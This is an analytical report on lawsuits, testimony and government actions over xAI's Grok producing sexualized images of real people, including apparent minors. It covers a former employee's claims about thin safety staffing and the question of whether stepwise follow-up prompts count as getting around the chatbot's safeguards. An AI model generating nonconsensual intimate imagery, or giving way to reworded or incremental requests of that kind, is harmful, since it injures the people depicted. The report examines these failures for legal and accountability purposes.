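Tests and counts record what Grok produced, but they show little about what the company's managers knew or how the images affected the people in them. Testimony and lawsuits can supply some of that information, but most of it comes from people with something to gain, such as damages, a court order or a new law.

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, gives one side's version of events. When a company asks a court to dismiss a case early, the judge usually assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so a ruling that lets the case continue doesn't prove anything about Grok. Lawsuits become more informative later, when the two sides have to exchange internal documents. None of the cases below appears to have reached trial.

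### Devin Kim's account of safety work at xAI

Devin Kim worked at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025 and built software that its researchers used to train and evaluate Grok. BKReader reports that he told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there.

The figure is hard to interpret. xAI had about 30 employees when Kim arrived and later had thousands, so 200 probably describes the technical staff at one time. "Safety training" usually means teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Kim may not have been counting engineers who built image filters or X's own moderators. There is no comparable figure for a rival company. But if the figure is right, three people had to cover everything from biological weapons to racial bias, which would have left them little time to work on edited photographs.

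Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, does not give the number of safety staff. In it, Kim alleges that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and said that AI "will kill us all anyway". Kim gave Musk an update on a safety project on 12 September 2025 and planned to present the work to the company's leaders the following week. On 15 September, Ba told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. According to Kim, Hendrycks called him later that night and said Ba had kept changing the reason for the dismissal.

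These claims are specific, and several people could confirm or deny them, but some of those people have interests of their own. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, so Hendrycks is both Kim's most useful witness and his colleague. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his company shares from vesting, which would be a serious wrong but would have little to do with how the company treated safety.

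The complaint contains little about sexualized images. Kim's warnings concerned bias, bombs and biological weapons, and his lawyers cite the images only as later events that they say proved him right. He came closest to the subject in December 2024, when he complained to Ba and Hendrycks, after xAI released Grok's image generator, that too few resources went to safety. He does not allege that he warned them about edits of real people. He would have understood the problem, because at his previous employer, Scale AI, he had led a project that produced data for training OpenAI's systems to detect violent or pornographic material.

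Kim also left xAI three months before the wave of sexualized images, so he has no inside knowledge of the safeguards Menin encountered in October 2026. But he was at the company when it added photo editing to the @Grok account in the spring of 2025. If internal messages about that decision come out in his lawsuit, they would be much better evidence than his general impression of the company's priorities.

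Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him. He says that Ba misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. If true, this would weaken any theory that Musk himself opposed safeguards. It also helps Kim's case by presenting him as someone who followed Musk's wishes. Musk did not reply when Kim asked for his job back.

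Kim told the Council that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. The closest match in his complaint is the episode with the coding model. Kang's article relays a local broadcaster's report that has been translated through Korean, so Kim may have used different words.

California's whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they are wrong, so Kim could win in court without proving that Grok was unsafe. He could also lose because Ba had another reason to fire him, even if every warning was correct. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions in June, according to the agency's report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). They appear not to have answered the allegations publicly since then, and there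 are no reports of a ruling.

### What Castillo Madrid said about Kim

At the hearing, Gabriela Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or the allegations he had raised. Kang reports that Menin told reporters afterward, "I believe she is lying even under oath."

Menin had some reason to be suspicious. The lawsuit named SpaceX as a defendant, and Reuters had covered it four months earlier, just before the company's stock market debut. A senior manager of government affairs preparing to testify about AI safety would normally have come across it. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and the published accounts of the hearing don't show what Castillo Madrid knew. She may have prepared badly. Company lawyers also sometimes keep witnesses away from a live case so that their testimony can't affect it.

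Whichever explanation is right, her answer neither disputed nor confirmed any of Kim's account. Menin had a political reason to highlight an insider's story. In October she introduced a bill, Introduction 2605, that would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies that break the law.

### Jess Asato's case in London

Jess Asato, the Labour member of parliament for Lowestoft, also testified to the Council about Grok, probably at the second hearing, on 16 October. BKReader's wording could fit either hearing, but her dispute is only with SpaceXAI, which missed the first and was the subject of the second.

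Users prompted Grok to make sexualized images of Asato in early 2026, after she publicly criticized Musk and the chatbot. In June, she filed a claim at the High Court in London, alleging misuse of private information and breach of UK data protection law. Her evidence includes a video that she says showed her being prepared for an assault (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). She wants damages and a formal acknowledgment that xAI acted unlawfully.

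Asato's data protection claim could matter beyond her case. New York's main laws on fake intimate images apply only when somebody shares the picture. Data protection law covers the use of information about an identifiable person, which can include a photograph of their face. If the court decides that xAI used Asato's personal data when Grok generated the images, a company could be liable for a picture that nobody shares. xAI could reply that the user chose what to make, or that an invented body isn't information about her.

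The privacy claim raises a similar difficulty, because a fake picture reveals no real secret. English courts have accepted that information can be private even if it is false, which helps Asato. Her lawyers also argue that the users who typed the prompts are not solely responsible, because the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible.

In late July, Asato also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from creating manipulated images of her. Reuters reported the request on 28 July, and it is the latest publicly known step in the case.

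Such an order would be difficult to carry out for one person, because xAI would have to compare every upload with a stored record of her face. Suppose the comparison misses 1 percent of photographs, independently of one another (an invented figure). Someone who tried 69 different pictures of her would then have about an even chance of getting at least one past it:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

A politician may easily have that many photographs online. The company would have to keep the comparison working every time it replaced the model. Refusing sexualized edits of everyone would also protect people who can't afford to sue.

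Asato and Menin are both politicians whose portraits anyone can download. Menin made her own picture to prove a point, but Asato neither made nor agreed to the images of her, so the objection that Menin's demonstration had no victim doesn't apply to Asato's case. Her case also suggests that users were retaliating, since they targeted her after she criticized Grok. Politicians who propose restricting the software may expect the same treatment.

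Menin's picture is better evidence of how Grok behaved in the autumn of 2026, because the images of Asato are months older and may predate some of the company's safeguards. Neither case shows how often such requests succeed. Nobody has published how many requests Grok refused before it produced the images of Asato, or whether the users began with a portrait.

### Suits by other people depicted

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in mid-January 2026. She alleges that Grok generated sexually explicit images of her without her consent, according to Delouya and Gold in *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images*. Baldocchi discusses her suit in *Defective by Design* as an example of emerging liability for AI companies.

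Under a design claim, a manufacturer is responsible for harm that a safer, practical design would have prevented. The Reuters test from the same month could be strong evidence for such a claim, because rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok carried out. The company might answer that software isn't legally a product, or that users caused the harm. It could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defense seems weaker for Grok than for an ordinary forum, because Grok generated the pictures itself.

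In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 23 January, an anonymous woman sued xAI on behalf of herself and others in a similar position. She alleges that Grok undressed women and girls in images posted publicly on X, and that the pictures "can never be erased". StateScoop's *Baltimore sues X, claiming Grok lacks ‘meaningful guardrails’ for explicit deepfakes* (2026) reports that more than 100 people brought a class action with nearly identical wording in January. If it is the same suit, the number is probably a misunderstanding. The complaint names one plaintiff, and federal law generally requires this kind of class action to cover at least 100 people, who do not have to take part in it.

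In the summer of 2026, new plaintiffs who say Grok generated child sexual abuse material depicting them joined a class action against xAI. Their amended complaint also names Stability AI, another developer of image models, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026), published by their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. With two developers in the case, the plaintiffs may have to prove which company's software made each image, and will probably need the companies' records to do it.

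In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). His denial covers only what he knew and only nudity. It could be true even if the Center for Countering Digital Hate was right that Grok had posted thousands of sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, because the center also counted pictures without nudity.

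Counts of publicly posted images would miss some of the worst cases. The broadcaster KQED describes court records in which a woman alleges that her father used Grok to turn photographs of her as a minor into sexual images. Nobody shared these images on X, and the restrictions on the public @Grok account would not have prevented them.

Where these cases are heard may affect their outcome. Since November 2024, X has directed its users to sue in the federal courts of northern Texas, a district that doesn't include its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping". It is debatable whether such a rule can bind people who appear in a picture they didn't make, particularly if the picture was never on X.

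### The city and state cases

Attorneys general can prosecute some crimes, but the cases that cities and states have brought over Grok are civil. The governments therefore don't have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and nobody faces prison in these cases.

Baltimore sued in March 2026, the first American city to do so. StateScoop reports that the city accuses X, xAI and other Musk companies of breaking local consumer protection law by designing and releasing Grok in a way that let users make explicit images of real people. The city defines harm unusually broadly, arguing that residents suffered by encountering such images on "a mainstream consumer social media platform", so it may not need to identify a Baltimore resident depicted in one.

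Baltimore dates the problem to August 2025, when it says X made a "clothing-removal feature" free, and to a new Grok model in November. "Clothing-removal feature" is probably the city's own description of a general editing tool. Baltimore also mentions the surge that followed Musk's bikini post. Both changes came before that surge, so they are unlikely to explain it on their own.

Baltimore also alleges that after the outcry xAI put its most controversial tools "behind a paywall while leaving the underlying risks intact". That fairly describes the change of 8 January, but six days later X announced restrictions that also applied to paying users. Baltimore replies that these still fell short of industry standards. The January tests support the city's allegation about the app, though sexualized images had become rarer on X's public account.

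On 16 January, before Baltimore complained, California ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The letter cited "spicy mode". ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse* reports that state officials said xAI had promoted the feature as a marketing tool and that the feature had contributed to the spread of nonconsensual images.

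A bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, including Washington State's, also wrote to xAI that month. It asked the company to explain how it would make Grok unable to produce such images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible. The group also wanted X users to be able to control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI over Grok's Creation*. That control would have done little for Menin, because a setting on her X account wouldn't apply to a headshot downloaded from somewhere else.

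Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, and New Mexico sued about a week later. All three had signed the letter, which could help them because it sets a date after which xAI can hardly claim that it didn't know about the problem. The company had announced restrictions in January and the number of public images fell, so it would be too strong to say that it simply ignored the warning. The states could more defensibly accuse it of knowing that its measures were incomplete and leaving the gaps open. To prove that, they would need internal test results or evidence that Grok kept complying with requests for such images long afterward. Menin's picture, made about nine months after the letter, is a small piece of such evidence.

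Oregon and Virginia go further and allege that the company built "spicy mode" to produce nudity, AP reports. This may well be true, but a tool that makes nude pictures of invented adults is lawful in most places. The states' case would be much stronger if they could show that the company expected people to use the mode on photographs of real people, or that it considered and rejected a filter to prevent this. Virginia's comparison with rival developers helps because it suggests that the company had a choice.

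The allegation about "spicy mode" has no clear connection to Menin's demonstration, because the published accounts don't mention her turning the setting on. If she made her picture without it, the weakness was in Grok's ordinary editing tool, and removing "spicy mode" would not have fixed it.

### Whether a few follow-up prompts amount to evasion

Silverman reported that when Oregon and Virginia sued, the company's spokesperson blamed offenders who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company says it designed those safeguards to refuse "any request" for explicit images of minors or real people.

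The word "circumvention" is more reasonably reserved for users who hide what they want, or who try another route after Grok has refused, than applied to anyone who obtains a forbidden picture. Under the broader definition, the defense could never be wrong, because every failure of a safeguard would count as proof that somebody evaded it.

Uploading an official headshot hides nothing. Follow-up prompts are harder to classify, because a user may be refining a picture, as xAI's own documentation describes, or breaking a refused request into smaller pieces. The instructions could look identical in both cases, and the difference is whether Grok had already refused. SpaceXAI could fairly call it a workaround if Grok refused a direct request and Menin then got the same result in steps, but the newspaper reports mention no refusal.

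Even a deliberate workaround of this kind would hardly be "aggressive". It takes a few sentences and no technical knowledge, and a teenager could discover it by accident. A company that promises to refuse "any request" should expect users to reword their instructions or work toward the result in steps.

The company's explanation is more convincing for some of the other abuse. The most active users in the Delft study made such images repeatedly and may well have learned which wording worked. But the explanation doesn't fit the Reuters test, in which the reporters told Grok that the person had not agreed.

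Blaming offenders also doesn't answer the design claims, because Baltimore and the states don't have to show that the users were innocent. A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague is responsible for it, but the company may still have been careless in giving him an easy way to make it.

The spokesperson said the company had tightened its safeguards after misuse "earlier this year". It probably did so before the October hearing, in which case Menin got her picture from the tightened version. If the company made important changes after the hearing, her demonstration would not be evidence about Grok's current safeguards, but it would be odd for the company not to say it had fixed the problem she showed.
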